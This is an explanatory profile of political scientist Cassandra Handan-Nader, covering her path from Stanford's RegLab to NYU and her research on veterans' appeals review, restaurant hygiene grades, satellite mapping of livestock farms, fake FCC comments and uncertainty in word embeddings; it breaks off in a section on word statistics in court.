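# Cassandra Handan-Nader: career and research from Stanford's RegLab to New York University

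## Who is Cassandra Handan-Nader, and how did she get from Stanford to NYU?

Cassandra Handan-Nader, who also goes by Sandy, is a political scientist at New York University (NYU). She uses machine learning to measure conflict in American politics, especially the distance between the two parties, and to analyze legal and regulatory records too large for people to read. Before NYU, she spent eight years at Stanford University, first as a research fellow and then as a doctoral student. She did much of her work there with Daniel Ho, a law professor who directs the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which works with government agencies on data and evaluation.

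Her career matters to the study of government data and algorithms because she has both tested whether government programmes work and built tools that agencies could use to run them, work that different people usually do. RegLab credits a study of veterans' benefits "led by Sandy Handan-Nader" with setting off an inquiry by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, followed by a congressional hearing and a report. GAO cited the study in a footnote to its November 2023 report on quality assurance at the board that decides veterans' appeals, but the footnote cannot establish what started the inquiry.

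### From English to data science

In her curriculum vitae (CV) dated March 10, Handan-Nader (2026) lists her first degree as a B.A. in English from Stanford, awarded with distinction in June 2011, with interdisciplinary honors in education. Her honors thesis won the Firestone Medal and the David M. Kennedy prize. While still an undergraduate, in spring 2010, she was a teaching assistant for an introductory statistics course in Stanford's psychology department, which gave her its undergraduate teaching award that year.

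She went straight to Columbia University on a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship and finished an M.A. in Quantitative Methods in the Social Sciences in May 2012. In both terms of that year, she assisted in a quantitative techniques course at Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs.

Her CV lists only academic jobs, and the entries jump from 2012 to 2016. An earlier RegLab biography partly fills this gap by describing her work as a freelance data scientist in energy, healthcare and journalism, but it gives no clients or dates. She still lists technical skills that would suit such work, from databases to interactive web charts and maps.

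### The law school fellowship

In 2016 she came back to Stanford as a research fellow at the law school. According to RegLab's earlier biography, her job was to design and analyse policy evaluations for the "administrative state", the agencies that carry out laws and rule on individual cases.

The most trustworthy policy evaluations are usually randomized. An agency, or a researcher working with it, randomly chooses which people, offices or neighbourhoods get a programme, so that those with it and those without it should be alike on average in every other way. If the two groups later differ by more than chance would explain, evaluators attribute the difference to the programme. Without random assignment, the keenest offices tend to sign up first, and nobody can separate the programme's effect from that of keenness.

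It is not entirely clear where Handan-Nader held this fellowship. Her CV lists it at RegLab from 2016 to 2018, and RegLab's current biography of her agrees. But Ho, the lab's founding director, dates his directorship only from 2018 in a CV from about 2019. Accounts from around that time don't mention the lab. Stanford News' *Stanford scholars show how machine learning can help environmental monitoring and enforcement* (2019) describes her as "then a research fellow at Stanford Law School", and Stanford Law School's *Using AI to Improve the Environment*, on the same research, describes her as a former fellow of the law school.

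RegLab's own description gives no founding date, so some doubt remains. Most likely, she joined Ho's research at the law school in 2016, and Ho set up the lab under its present name in 2018, about when her earlier fellowship ended. Later biographies would then have used the new name for the old job. If so, her first post at a lab called RegLab was the graduate student fellowship she held from 2018 to 2024, alongside her doctorate.

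### Daniel Ho and RegLab

Ho is trained in both law and statistics, which helps explain the lab. By his own account, he earned a Ph.D. in government from Harvard in 2004, with a dissertation on causal inference (the statistics of telling causes from coincidences) in political science and law, and a law degree from Yale in 2005. He then clerked for a federal appeals judge and joined Stanford's law faculty in 2006. Stanford Law School's *Daniel E. Ho* now lists him as professor of law and of political science, and by courtesy of computer science. According to his biography, he has also served on the committee that advised the White House on artificial intelligence and as senior advisor on responsible AI at the Department of Labor.

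Ho had published on restaurant hygiene grades as early as 2012, four years before Handan-Nader arrived. Her early papers with him include a study of restaurant grading and a trial of mandated disclosure in King County, which includes Seattle. A fellow in this position joins a research programme that already has its questions and its contacts in government. Her published work from these years was joint, and some of it continued research Ho had been doing for a long time.

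RegLab describes its staff as engineers, data scientists, social scientists and legal experts who work with agencies ranging from federal departments to cities. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab)*, such a lab is needed because government increasingly lacks the capacity to apply current scientific methods to its own programmes. Philanthropy pays for the work. Stanford Impact Labs, a university initiative that funds research partnerships, committed $3.5 million to RegLab over four years. In its partnerships with agencies, the lab helps design a programme or tool, helps the agency put it into practice, and measures the results. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, it worked with Santa Clara County's public health department on using data to get testing, contact tracing and vaccines to vulnerable communities.

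Much of RegLab's work has no visible connection with Handan-Nader. One of its main projects concerns tax audits. Stanford Impact Labs reports that the lab's findings led the Internal Revenue Service to commit to an "overhaul" of its audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which about 31 million taxpayers claim. Another main project, with the Department of Labor, concerns unemployment insurance. She lists no publications on either subject. Her papers with Ho deal mostly with veterans' appeals, restaurant inspection, livestock farms and legal language.

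The lab's projects and Handan-Nader's own work use machine learning, which Stanford News defines as "teaching a computer how to identify and analyze patterns in data". In the most common version, people give a program many examples labeled with the right answers, such as aerial photographs marked "farm" or "no farm", and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its guesses match the labels. This saves people from writing a rule for what a farm looks like. They still have to test the program on photographs it has not processed, because it can fit its examples closely and still fail on new ones.

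Handan-Nader and Ho trained a program to find large livestock farms from the air, a project that spanned her two roles at Stanford. In *Deep learning to map concentrated animal feeding operations*, a post he wrote with Handan-Nader, Ho traces the idea to a class he taught on livestock production and the environment. She began the work as a fellow at the law school, and by the time the paper came out in April 2019, she was a doctoral student in a different department.

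### The doctorate

Handan-Nader entered Stanford's political science programme in 2018 and received her Ph.D. in June 2024, with a minor in computational and mathematical engineering. A Stanford Graduate Research Fellowship supported her from 2018 to 2023. In her final year she held a dissertation fellowship from the university's Institute for Research in the Social Sciences and a research fellowship from its Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society (PACS).

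By then, her research had shifted from agencies to parties. According to Stanford PACS's *Cassandra Handan-Nader*, her dissertation was about improving the measurement of extremism and polarization in American politics. Polarization here means the distance between the two parties' political positions, as represented by their candidates and legislators. Regulation had become one part of a "broader research agenda". According to the same biography, she was in both RegLab and the political science department's Democracy and Polarization Lab at the same time.

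Handan-Nader does not give the title of her dissertation or name its committee members in her CV. The working papers she listed on her website towards the end of her doctorate suggest what she was working on. One was on measuring partisan polarization in Congress, and another, with two co-authors, was on polarization and state legislative elections. A third was on correspondence analysis, a method that places the rows and columns of a table of counts in a shared space, so that similar ones lie close together. Any of these might have been a dissertation chapter, but she does not label them as such. The *American Journal of Political Science* has since accepted the paper on state elections, and a paper of hers on correspondence analysis appeared in the *Journal of Computational and Graphical Statistics* in 2026.

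In her second and third years, Handan-Nader assisted in graduate courses on regression and on causal inference, and in an undergraduate course on American political institutions. In 2022 and 2023, she helped develop the curriculum for an undergraduate course, Data Science & Social Systems.

### Two sets of co-authors

Her collaborators fall into two groups with little overlap. Her March 2026 CV lists 13 papers and one book chapter. Ho co-wrote eight of the papers, and Andrew Hall, a Stanford political scientist who studies elections, co-wrote three others. She wrote the remaining two alone.

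Handan-Nader and Ho wrote two papers with David Ames and David Marcus on mass adjudication, in which an agency decides very large numbers of individual cases. One examines the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputes over veterans' benefits. Zoe Ashwood, another research fellow at Stanford, co-wrote the restaurant grading research and helped conceive the livestock project. Becky Elias worked on the King County trial.

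Handan-Nader's later work with Ho includes research on language. They wrote with Peter Henderson and Andrea Vallebueno about the tension between measuring what words mean from large collections of text and the way judges interpret them. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024), which she and Ho wrote with Vallebueno and the Stanford computer scientist Christopher Manning, concerns the lists of numbers that represent words, each computed from the words that appear near the one it represents. The paper presents a way to estimate how far off these numbers might be when there is little text to compute them from.

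Andrew Myers co-authored all three election papers that she wrote with Hall. Jesse Yoder, Tobias Nowacki, Daniel Thompson and Jennifer Wu worked on the two about absentee and mail voting, and Chenoa Yorgason and Hanna Folsz joined them on the later one. Another election paper tests a neighbour-to-neighbour campaign to get out the vote in Virginia's 2017 state elections. She wrote that one with Ho, Alison Morantz and Tom Rutter rather than with Hall.

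Ho co-authored every paper Handan-Nader published in 2019 and 2020. Her two most recent papers are the one on state elections, with Myers and Hall, and the one on correspondence analysis, which she wrote alone.

### New York University

Handan-Nader became an assistant professor in NYU's Wilf Family Department of Politics in September 2024, three months after finishing her doctorate. RegLab's current biography lists her in that post and describes her interests as measuring polarization in Congress, estimating the ideological positions of candidates for state and federal office, and adapting machine learning to large regulatory and legal problems, so she has continued her earlier line of work alongside the newer one.

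At NYU she taught the graduate course Quantitative Methods III: Machine Learning in spring and fall 2025, and the undergraduate course Introduction to Research Methods in Politics in spring 2026.

During the 2025–2026 academic year she also belonged to a faculty learning community on generative AI literacy for the social sciences. Handan-Nader lists this as service, along with her reviewing for the *American Political Science Review*, *Political Analysis* and other journals. None of her 13 papers is about generative AI, but she took part in a 2025 NYU session of lightning talks on the effects of AI on research and society.

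Most of her other talks that year were to political scientists. She presented at Princeton's Center for the Study of Democratic Politics, Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, and Polmeth, a political methodology conference held at Emory University. By March, she had listed one engagement for 2026, as a discussant at an NYU conference on empirical research on East Asia.

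## What did her evaluations of government programmes find?

In 2019 and 2020, Handan-Nader and Ho published evaluations of internal checks on veterans' appeal decisions and public hygiene grades for restaurants. Officials or scholars had credited both programmes with benefits, but Handan-Nader and Ho did not find those benefits when they used better data or random selection. The veterans' issue received more attention afterwards, when federal auditors and a House subcommittee took up the same problem.

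### How the Board checked its own work

A veteran who disagrees with a benefits decision by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), usually about disability pay, can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals and then to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. This independent court can uphold the Board's decision, reverse it, or send it back for the Board to decide again (a "remand"). Mistakes are serious because the queue is long. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), about 90 judges faced more than 425,000 pending cases, and a disputed claim took seven years on average to resolve.

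In 1998 the Board set up a programme called Quality Review. It drew about one draft decision in 20 at random, and a team of full-time attorneys read each one for legal errors. If they found an error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The Board also used these reviews to calculate an "accuracy rate", the share of reviewed decisions in which the team found no error. For more than a decade it reported a rate between 91 and 95 percent to Congress and the public.

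Quality Review was therefore supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that the court sent back.

### A lottery that doubled as an experiment

The Board drew cases at random to get a fair sample, not to test the programme. The draw also produced the two comparable groups that a randomized evaluation needs, one reviewed and one not. This is a natural experiment, in which researchers analyze the results of a treatment that somebody assigned by chance, or nearly so, for reasons unrelated to research.

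For *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues used the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, which no outside researchers had worked with before. They also interviewed officials and obtained internal records under the Freedom of Information Act. One author, David Ames, had run the Board's Office of Quality Review. His role gave the team unusual knowledge of the programme, but he had already come to suspect that its work did not benefit veterans. His suspicion could not affect which cases the Board selected, because they were drawn at random.

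The researchers compared how often veterans appealed the two groups of decisions and how often the court sent those decisions back. Review had "no appreciable effects" on either outcome, and they describe their estimates as precise.

The precision matters because a small study can miss a real effect. Five percent of 600,000 cases is 30,000 reviewed decisions. If veterans appealed 8 percent of all decisions, then by a rough calculation, chance alone would seldom move the appeal rate in a random group of 30,000 by more than about 0.3 percentage points. A review process that prevented one appeal in ten would lower the rate by 0.8 points, easily enough to detect.

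A judge who receives a memorandum may write better decisions from then on, including decisions that nobody reviews. Reviewed and unreviewed decisions would then improve together, and this kind of comparison would miss the improvement. The null result is strong evidence that reviewing a particular draft did not protect that draft from appeal or remand, but weaker evidence about whether the programme improved judges' habits in general.

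### Why a high accuracy rate got in the way

Ho and colleagues argued from the internal records that the programme's ineffectiveness was "likely by design", because its two jobs conflicted. Every error the team recorded lowered the accuracy rate, which the Board used to defend its performance before Congress. A lenient standard kept the rate high but left the attorneys with few errors to correct.

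Such a programme could correct few decisions. If the team reads 5 percent of all decisions and finds errors in 6 percent of those, its memoranda reach 3 decisions in every 1,000.

Ho and David Marcus, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave more figures in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Handan-Nader was not a co-author. The review team identified defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate that the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as error-free, the court reversed or remanded three-quarters of them.

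The three-quarters figure covers only decisions that veterans and their lawyers chose to appeal, presumably the weaker ones, so it does not show that three-quarters of all the Board's decisions were wrong. The one-sixth figure is better evidence of leniency because it comes from comparing two readings of the same decisions, although an attorney checking a draft has a different job from a court hearing an argument against it.

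An accuracy rate also depends on what counts as an error. GAO reported in 2002 that the Board's rate for the previous year would have been 92 percent instead of 87 percent if the Board had not counted formatting mistakes.

People inside the department had doubts as well. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." VA's general counsel questioned the accuracy rate in 2010 because the court was sending back so many decisions. In 2017 about 100 of the Board's staff attorneys sent congressional committees a statement of lost confidence, complaining of higher production quotas and poor training. The Board then raised its output from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, and still reported 94 percent accuracy.

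This evidence makes a good case that the measure was too forgiving. The claim about design is harder to establish because it concerns what officials intended, which the random draw cannot show. For that claim, the authors rely on their records and interviews.

### What the law requires of mass adjudication

Ames, Handan-Nader and the same two co-authors took up the legal side in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, published in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2020. They start from *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 case in which the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their benefits. *Goldberg* rests on the idea that agencies will decide more accurately if people have the kind of procedural rights they would have in court. Federal agencies now decide more cases than all the ordinary federal courts combined. The authors argue that many of these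 agencies nonetheless fail to decide cases accurately enough.

The Board study's results counted against the conclusion of many scholars that agencies should use better management, through internal rules and quality checks, to achieve what court-like hearings had not. The authors describe the study as the first rigorous test of that proposal. They also traced the history of quality assurance at three federal agencies and found years of false starts and confusion over what the checks were for.

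Handan-Nader and her co-authors propose combining outside intervention, oversight by the people and groups affected, and internal management. They argue that neither court-imposed remedies nor agencies' management of themselves will fix the problem alone. Their specific reforms are based on a pilot that Ames designed while he ran the review office.

Their evidence supports their criticism of the old programme better than their proposal to replace it. One programme at one agency failed, and they give a plausible explanation of why an agency that grades itself will tend to grade generously, which is a reason to want outside scrutiny. But the natural experiment tested only the old programme, so it cannot show how well the proposed replacement would work.

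### The GAO audit and the House hearing

GAO audited the Board's quality process from July 2022 to November 2023. By then the Board was working under a 2017 law that had redesigned the appeals system, and a different office was doing the reviews, but the method had changed little. Attorneys still read a random sample of drafts, looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable", and wrote to judges about any they found.

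Elizabeth Curda, the GAO director responsible for the work, presented the results to a House subcommittee on November 29, 2023 (Curda 2023, *VA Disability Benefits*). She reported that a single official calculated the accuracy rate, with no written procedure and nobody checking the result. The Board had misplaced the original error data for 2019 and 2020 and reconstructed them from old memos and emails, but GAO could not reproduce the published rates from the reconstructed data. The Board did not track whether judges corrected the errors that reviewers pointed out, and had not fully analyzed why the court sent so many decisions back. In fiscal years 2019 to 2022, the court wholly or partly remanded more than 80 percent of the cases that veterans appealed to it. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons for remand concerned inadequate explanations by the Board.

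GAO found that the Board lacked the evidence to know whether reviews had an effect. GAO did not repeat the 2019 test, so its audit does not confirm that reviews had no effect.

At the hearing, subcommittee chairman Morgan Luttrell asked how the Board's rate could exceed 90 percent when the court kept catching the same mistakes (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Examining the VA Appeals Process*, official transcript, 2024). Kenneth Arnold, the Board's vice chairman, answered that veterans leave more than 92 percent of its decisions unappealed. He said the reviewers sample every kind of decision, while the court receives only cases in which the Board "could not get to yes". In 78 percent of appeals, he added, lawyers for the veteran and for VA agree to a remand before a judge sees the case, much as they would settle a lawsuit.

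Zachary Stolz, a partner in a law firm that represents veterans, disputed this account in written testimony. He argued that when VA's lawyers agree to a remand, they are agreeing that the Board made an error. In the cases that judges decided on the merits in fiscal year 2022, they upheld 411 Board decisions and at least partly set aside about 1,120, so the Board won outright about 27 percent of the time.

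Both men had a stake in the answer, and neither set of figures shows how many of the Board's decisions are wrong overall. Arnold is right that appealed cases are unrepresentative, but that does not explain why reviewers found so many fewer faults than the court did in the same decisions, which is the comparison Ho and colleagues had made.

### Where the recommendations stand

GAO made four recommendations in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). Its web page for the report lists two as closed and two as open, in entries dated March and July 2025.

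| What GAO asked the Board to do | The Board's response | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Write procedures for calculating the accuracy rate and keeping the data, and involve more than one official | Agreed in principle | Closed in GAO's list; the Board adopted written procedures in December 2024 |
| Monitor whether judges correct the errors that reviewers find | Agreed | Closed in GAO's list; judges now have 10 days to reply to an error memo |
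| Study the causes of common errors and court remands, and use the evidence to choose and assess remedies | Agreed in principle | Open |
| Study how to evaluate the consistency of judges' decisions | Disagreed | Open |

The Board has improved its record-keeping and now calls the figure a "quality assurance rate". It also calculates how often judges say they have corrected or will correct an error, and officials told GAO that this rate is high. But a high rate would not show that corrected decisions fare better in court. The third recommendation comes closest to addressing that question. The Board has hired a consultant to help with it, but GAO is waiting for a written plan and for examples of the Board using evidence in this way.

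The Board objected to the fourth recommendation, saying that judges should be independent and free from pressure, and that they will and should differ in how they apply the law to the facts of each case. GAO replied that it wanted a study, not uniform decisions. A judge who grants far more claims of a certain kind than the others might be misunderstanding the law, which training could fix. GAO's position seems stronger, since the Board can look for such patterns without telling any judge how to decide a case. GAO had already pointed out in 2002 that VA did not assess consistency across its regional offices and the Board.

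### Who led the study, and did it start the inquiry?

RegLab credits Handan-Nader with leading the study, while Stanford News called Ho its lead author. The journal lists Ho first and Handan-Nader second, ahead of Ames and Marcus. This order isn't alphabetical, so it probably reflects their roles to some degree. The law review article lists its authors alphabetically, so its order doesn't indicate their roles. Both descriptions of the study may be fair, since Handan-Nader could have led the data analysis in a project that Ho directed. RegLab's credit is some evidence of her leading role because Ho runs the lab.

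RegLab's claim that the study triggered GAO's inquiry is harder to confirm. Curda explained that "researchers and Congress" had raised questions about the quality of the Board's decisions and that someone, whom she did not name, had asked GAO to look into it. The study is the only source in her footnote to that remark, which gives RegLab's claim some support. But the audit began three years after the study came out, and GAO had already worked on the subject. In 2021, Curda testified that the Board had not yet adapted its quality process to the new appeals system.

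The study more clearly influenced the content of the audit. Curda drew on it twice more to support the recommendation on consistency, once for its statement that inconsistency among judges is a recurring problem and once for an example of how feedback could help a judge who had misread a court ruling. She also supported the recommendation with a 2021 report on quality assurance by Ho, Marcus and Gerald Ray, which Handan-Nader did not co-write.

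### Restaurant grades

Handan-Nader's restaurant research with Ho also tested a well-known claim that hygiene grades in Los Angeles County had reduced foodborne illness. The county began requiring restaurants to display letter grades in 1998. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared it with the rest of California and concluded in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20 percent. Their paper became a standard example of how disclosure can change behavior, on the reasoning that customers avoid restaurants with bad grades, so owners clean their kitchens.

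Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined this result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Using more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report, they found that it did not hold up. A very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness was unusually high beforehand and would have fallen with or without grades. When they ran the same comparison on other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

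That result removes the best-known evidence for hygiene grades, but it does not prove that grades never work. A direct test requires rolling grades out in random order, as King County, Washington, did. Handan-Nader, Ho and Becky Elias described the rollout in *Feasible policy evaluation by design* (2020).

The researchers used a stepped-wedge trial, in which every area eventually gets the programme, but in a random order. Suppose a county has three districts, and in January, before any of them has grades, each records 10 cases of food poisoning a month. The county draws lots, and North starts in February, East in March and West in April. If North falls to 8 cases in February, the grades may have prevented 2, unless East and West, which are still waiting, also fall to 8. In that case something else is responsible, perhaps the weather. The researchers repeat the comparison at each step until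 no district is left waiting.

| District | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | No grades | Grades | Grades | Grades |
| East | No grades | No grades | Grades | Grades |
| West | No grades | No grades | No grades | Grades |

The design suits governments because officials rarely want to deny a new service to half the public for research, and they often have to introduce it in stages anyway. Its weakness is that a county has few districts, which may differ a good deal even after a random draw. The authors dealt with this by adapting synthetic control methods, which combine several comparison areas, weighted so that together they closely match the area under study.

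In King County, Handan-Nader and her co-authors found no appreciable effect of the grades on foodborne illness, hospital admissions or how restaurants handled food. The grades may have made the public slightly more likely to report problems, which could raise counts of reported illness even where kitchens were no dirtier.

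## How has she used machine learning on government and legal data?

Handan-Nader's evaluations relied on records that agencies already kept, while her machine-learning projects deal with agencies that lack a basic record, such as a list of farms, or have more text than their staff can read. The best known of these projects is a search for livestock farms in aerial images, which she and Ho published in *Nature Sustainability* in 2019.

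### A missing map

The US legal term for these farms is concentrated animal feeding operations (CAFOs). Handan-Nader, Ho and Liu (2020) describe the research in more detail in a book chapter, *Deep Learning with Satellite Imagery to Enhance Environmental Enforcement*. They estimate that CAFOs produce nearly 40 percent of American livestock and 13 to 25 times as much waste as humans do. The law does not require farms to treat this manure, which can pollute water and air.

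Regulators nonetheless have no complete list of CAFOs. As De Witte (2019) explains in *How machine learning can help regulators*, the Clean Water Act requires permits only from operations that discharge pollutants into waterways, so a farm that merely might pollute can go unrecorded. Lawsuits over the Environmental Protection Agency's authority have also left its data out of date. In North Carolina, most poultry farms need no permit at all. Environmental groups have tried to fill the gap by studying aerial photographs, but one group took more than three years to cover a single state.

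Older mapping software did not help much. It sorted land pixel by pixel into types such as forest, water and crops, so it could misclassify livestock farms as part of the crop fields that often surround them. The standard national land cover map would classify 57 percent of North Carolina's permitted CAFOs as cropland.

### Retraining a network on North Carolina

Handan-Nader and Ho used a convolutional neural network, a program that passes an image through many layers of small filters. Early layers detect edges and colors, later ones combine these into shapes, and a final layer computes a probability for each label. Training all the layers from scratch usually takes hundreds of thousands of labeled images, far more than North Carolina's farms could supply.

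They therefore started with a network that other researchers had trained on a very large collection of other pictures. They kept its filters and retrained the final layer on images of farms, a shortcut called transfer learning. The filters reduce an image to a list of numbers, h. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score, w·h, and converts the score into a probability. Retraining changes only the weights, w. Transfer learning works because a filter that picks out long rectangles in ordinary photographs will also pick out barns.

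The images came from the US Department of Agriculture, which photographs the country about every three years. The researchers used a resolution of about one metre per pixel and cut North Carolina into 1,684,879 square tiles, each about 300 metres across. For examples of farms, they used a list that the Environmental Working Group and Waterkeeper Alliance had compiled by hand in 2013 and 2014. The photographs were slightly newer than the list, so a team of undergraduates checked the list against them. The finished set had just over 24,000 labeled tiles, and the researchers kept a quarter of them for testing.

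Only about one tile in 270 showed a CAFO. A program could be right more than 99 percent of the time by labelling every tile "no farm", so the researchers repeated the farm images in training until there were as many of them as other images. They also added images of lookalikes, including mobile home parks, aeroplane hangars and stadium bleachers, to train the network to reject them.

They trained one network for poultry and another for pigs, since a tile can contain both. To find a farm's position within a tile, they applied the weights w to the filters' response at each point, producing a heat map of the areas that had raised the score. They then cut a new tile centred on the hottest area. This could settle doubtful cases. In one case, the new tile included a pit of liquid manure, which is typical of pig farms, and the label changed to swine.

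### What the network found

The network found 589 poultry facilities that were not on the environmental groups' list, an increase of about 15 percent. Handan-Nader and colleagues think these extra farms probably reflect the different dates of the two searches, so the groups may not have overlooked them. People checked the 4,659 poultry sites that the network proposed and confirmed 73 percent, or about 3,400. The network missed 30 percent of the sites that the groups had found, or nearly 1,200 if the groups' total was about 3,900, as the 15 percent increase implies.

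The saving in labour is more impressive. The 4,659 proposed sites equal 0.28 percent of the number of tiles in the state. For a more thorough search, people could check the tiles from the highest score down, which the researchers estimated would find 95 percent of known CAFOs with under 10 percent of the effort of a manual census.

The test could cover only known farms, because nobody had a complete list. Once they had working prototypes, the researchers also stopped labeling randomly chosen tiles that the prototypes scored very low. Both the groups and the network could have missed a farm that looked unlike the others.

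In another test, Handan-Nader and Ho applied the poultry network to images from 2008 to 2016 of the area within 50 miles of a feed mill built in 2011. The network detected 93 percent of the poultry CAFOs there and was 97 percent accurate in determining which had appeared after the mill opened. An agency could use it to follow an industry's growth, although new photographs every three years are too infrequent for close monitoring. The network's estimates of farm size were rougher, correlating at 0.46 with the number of barns. It cannot detect whether a farm is polluting, but Handan-Nader and Ho hope that better images will eventually show discharges into waterways.

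### From one state to the country

Ho continued the work with colleagues at RegLab and Microsoft, without Handan-Nader. In *Mapping industrial poultry operations at scale with deep learning and aerial imagery*, Robinson, Chugg and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to mark individual barns pixel by pixel. They discarded any shape that was too big, too small or too square to be a poultry barn, or that lay across a road. This cut about 7.1 million shapes across the continental United States to 360,857 likely barns and produced the first open national map of its kind.

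In ten California counties, their method found 87 percent of known poultry facilities. Of its predictions in places that people had checked, 83 percent were correct. If the predictions in unchecked places were all wrong, only 19 percent of all its predictions would be correct. The team looked at some of the unchecked predictions and found both false alarms in the desert and likely farms that the human checkers had missed.

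Robinson and colleagues also tested Handan-Nader and Ho's network on the Delmarva Peninsula, on the East Coast. It found 94 percent of poultry facilities there, a good result for a region it was not trained on, and 71 percent of its predictions were correct. But it found only 54 percent when the farms were off-centre in their tiles. This is a serious weakness because an agency cannot centre tiles on farms it has not yet found, and would have to run the network on many overlapping tiles, which takes more computing.

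Other researchers have since built on the North Carolina data. Hoque, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *CAFOSat*, trained their first labeling program on it, used that program to pick out likely pig and poultry farms from a wider collection, and checked all 3,286 of them by hand. Their finished dataset covers 18,441 facilities in 20 states, compared with 4,984 in RegLab's. It also includes cattle and dairy farms, and counts of barns and manure ponds for some sites. Johnson (2025), in *Machine learning maps animal feeding operations to improve sustainability*, describes a model that uses data other than aerial images to predict where feeding operations are, with 87 percent accuracy.

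Farm locations also matter for health research. In September 2026, Stanford RegLab announced the first study to link living near CAFOs with the risk of preterm birth in California.

### Fake comments to a regulator

In a solo paper, Handan-Nader turned from images to text. US agencies generally have to invite public comments before they change a rule. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some online traffic over the rest. It received nearly 24 million comments, many of them fake.

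New York's attorney general later found fraud on both sides, as Axios reported in *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). A campaign involving broadband companies hired firms to offer people prizes, such as gift cards, in return for comments. The firms instead made up comments and signed them with real consumers' names. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of this. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments under fake names in support of the rules.

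Handan-Nader used this case in *Do fake online comments pose a threat to regulatory policymaking?* (2023). Stanford RegLab has released the comments in a dataset that marks the ones the FCC cited in its final order. A citation is a useful sign of influence because it means FCC staff found the comment and thought it worth mentioning.

The dataset also includes tables for searching the comments by keyword, and an example that uses a standard ranking formula called BM25. A comment scores higher the more often it contains the search words, with rare words counting for more and a correction for length. If a campaign submits a million copies of "I support net neutrality", they will fill the top results for that phrase, but a search for a technical term will exclude them and return an engineer's filing that uses it. How much mass comments hinder an agency's review therefore depends partly on how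 its staff search.

The answer to the question in her title also depends on what counts as a threat. Citations are good evidence of whether fake comments entered the FCC's stated reasons. They are weaker evidence of whether fake comments kept useful ones from being read, because a comment may go uncited for being unhelpful. They cannot show whether the fake comments misled people about public opinion or made them trust the process less.

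The FCC case may also be easier than future ones, so its lessons about detecting fakes may not carry over. According to *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, most of the 2017 fakes were easy to spot because their makers had swapped synonyms in a template. A sentence with eight slots and three options for each can take 6,561 forms, but they all read much alike. In the same study, people could not tell computer-written "deepfake" comments from human ones. Today's language models can write millions of comments with no template in common.

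### How certain is a word's position?

Handan-Nader and Ho worked with Vallebueno and Manning on GloVe-V, which adds a measure of uncertainty to GloVe, a popular word embedding method that Manning helped create. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts, such as "doctor" and "physician". Researchers use them to measure things like gender bias in old books, but usually treat the numbers as exact, even for words that appear only a few times. Vallebueno and Handan-Nader contributed equally to the GloVe-V paper.

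GloVe starts by counting how often each word j appears near each word i, a number written Xᵢⱼ. It gives word i a vector (a list of numbers) wᵢ, gives each neighbouring word j a "context" vector vⱼ, and adjusts them all until, as nearly as possible,

wᵢ·vⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Here bᵢ and cⱼ are constants for the two words. GloVe minimizes the squared errors, each multiplied by a weight f(Xᵢⱼ) that keeps very rare and very common pairs from counting too much.

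With everything free to move at once, the uncertainty is very hard to compute. GloVe-V therefore holds the context vectors and constants fixed at their final values. Only wᵢ is then unknown, and finding it is a weighted least-squares problem, the same kind of calculation as fitting a line through points when some points count for more. Statistics has a standard formula for the uncertainty of such a fit:

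Var(wᵢ) = σᵢ² [ Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) vⱼvⱼᵀ ]⁻¹

The sum runs over the words that appear near word i, and σᵢ² measures how badly the fitted vector reproduces the counts. Each extra neighbour makes the sum larger and its inverse smaller. In a simplified case where each vector is a single number and every neighbour adds 1 to the sum, a word with 4 neighbours has a variance of σ²/4 and a word with 100 has σ²/100. The margin of error depends on the square root of the variance, so it is five times smaller for the second word.

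The paper's examples use American English texts from 1900 to 1999. In one, the researchers ranked healthcare occupations by their closeness to "doctor". Ordinary GloVe gives "surgeon" and "dentist" different ranks, so a researcher might conclude that one is closer in meaning. With the uncertainty included, the difference has a p-value of 0.10, meaning that if the two were equally close, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. By the usual standard of one in twenty, that is not enough evidence to conclude which is closer.

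Researchers who measure prejudice by how closely texts associate Asian surnames with words for outsiders often drop the rare surnames, whose positions are unreliable. Handan-Nader and her coauthors found that using only the most frequent surnames exaggerated the bias, probably because those names tend to belong to historical figures such as Mao. GloVe-V lets researchers keep the rare names and report a suitable margin of error.

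The method works only for words that have more distinct neighbouring words than their vectors have numbers. In a collection of *New York Times* articles, 36 percent of words met this condition when vectors had 300 numbers, and 96 percent did when vectors had 50. The method also ignores any error in the context vectors, which it treats as known, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than it estimates. It doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of texts either, which is a particular problem in court.

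### Word statistics in court

When a law does not define a word, American judges often ask what the word means to an ordinary person. Some now look for the answer in large collections of text, a practice called corpus linguistics. If a park bans "vehicles", for example, a judge might check how often writers use that word to refer to bicycles.

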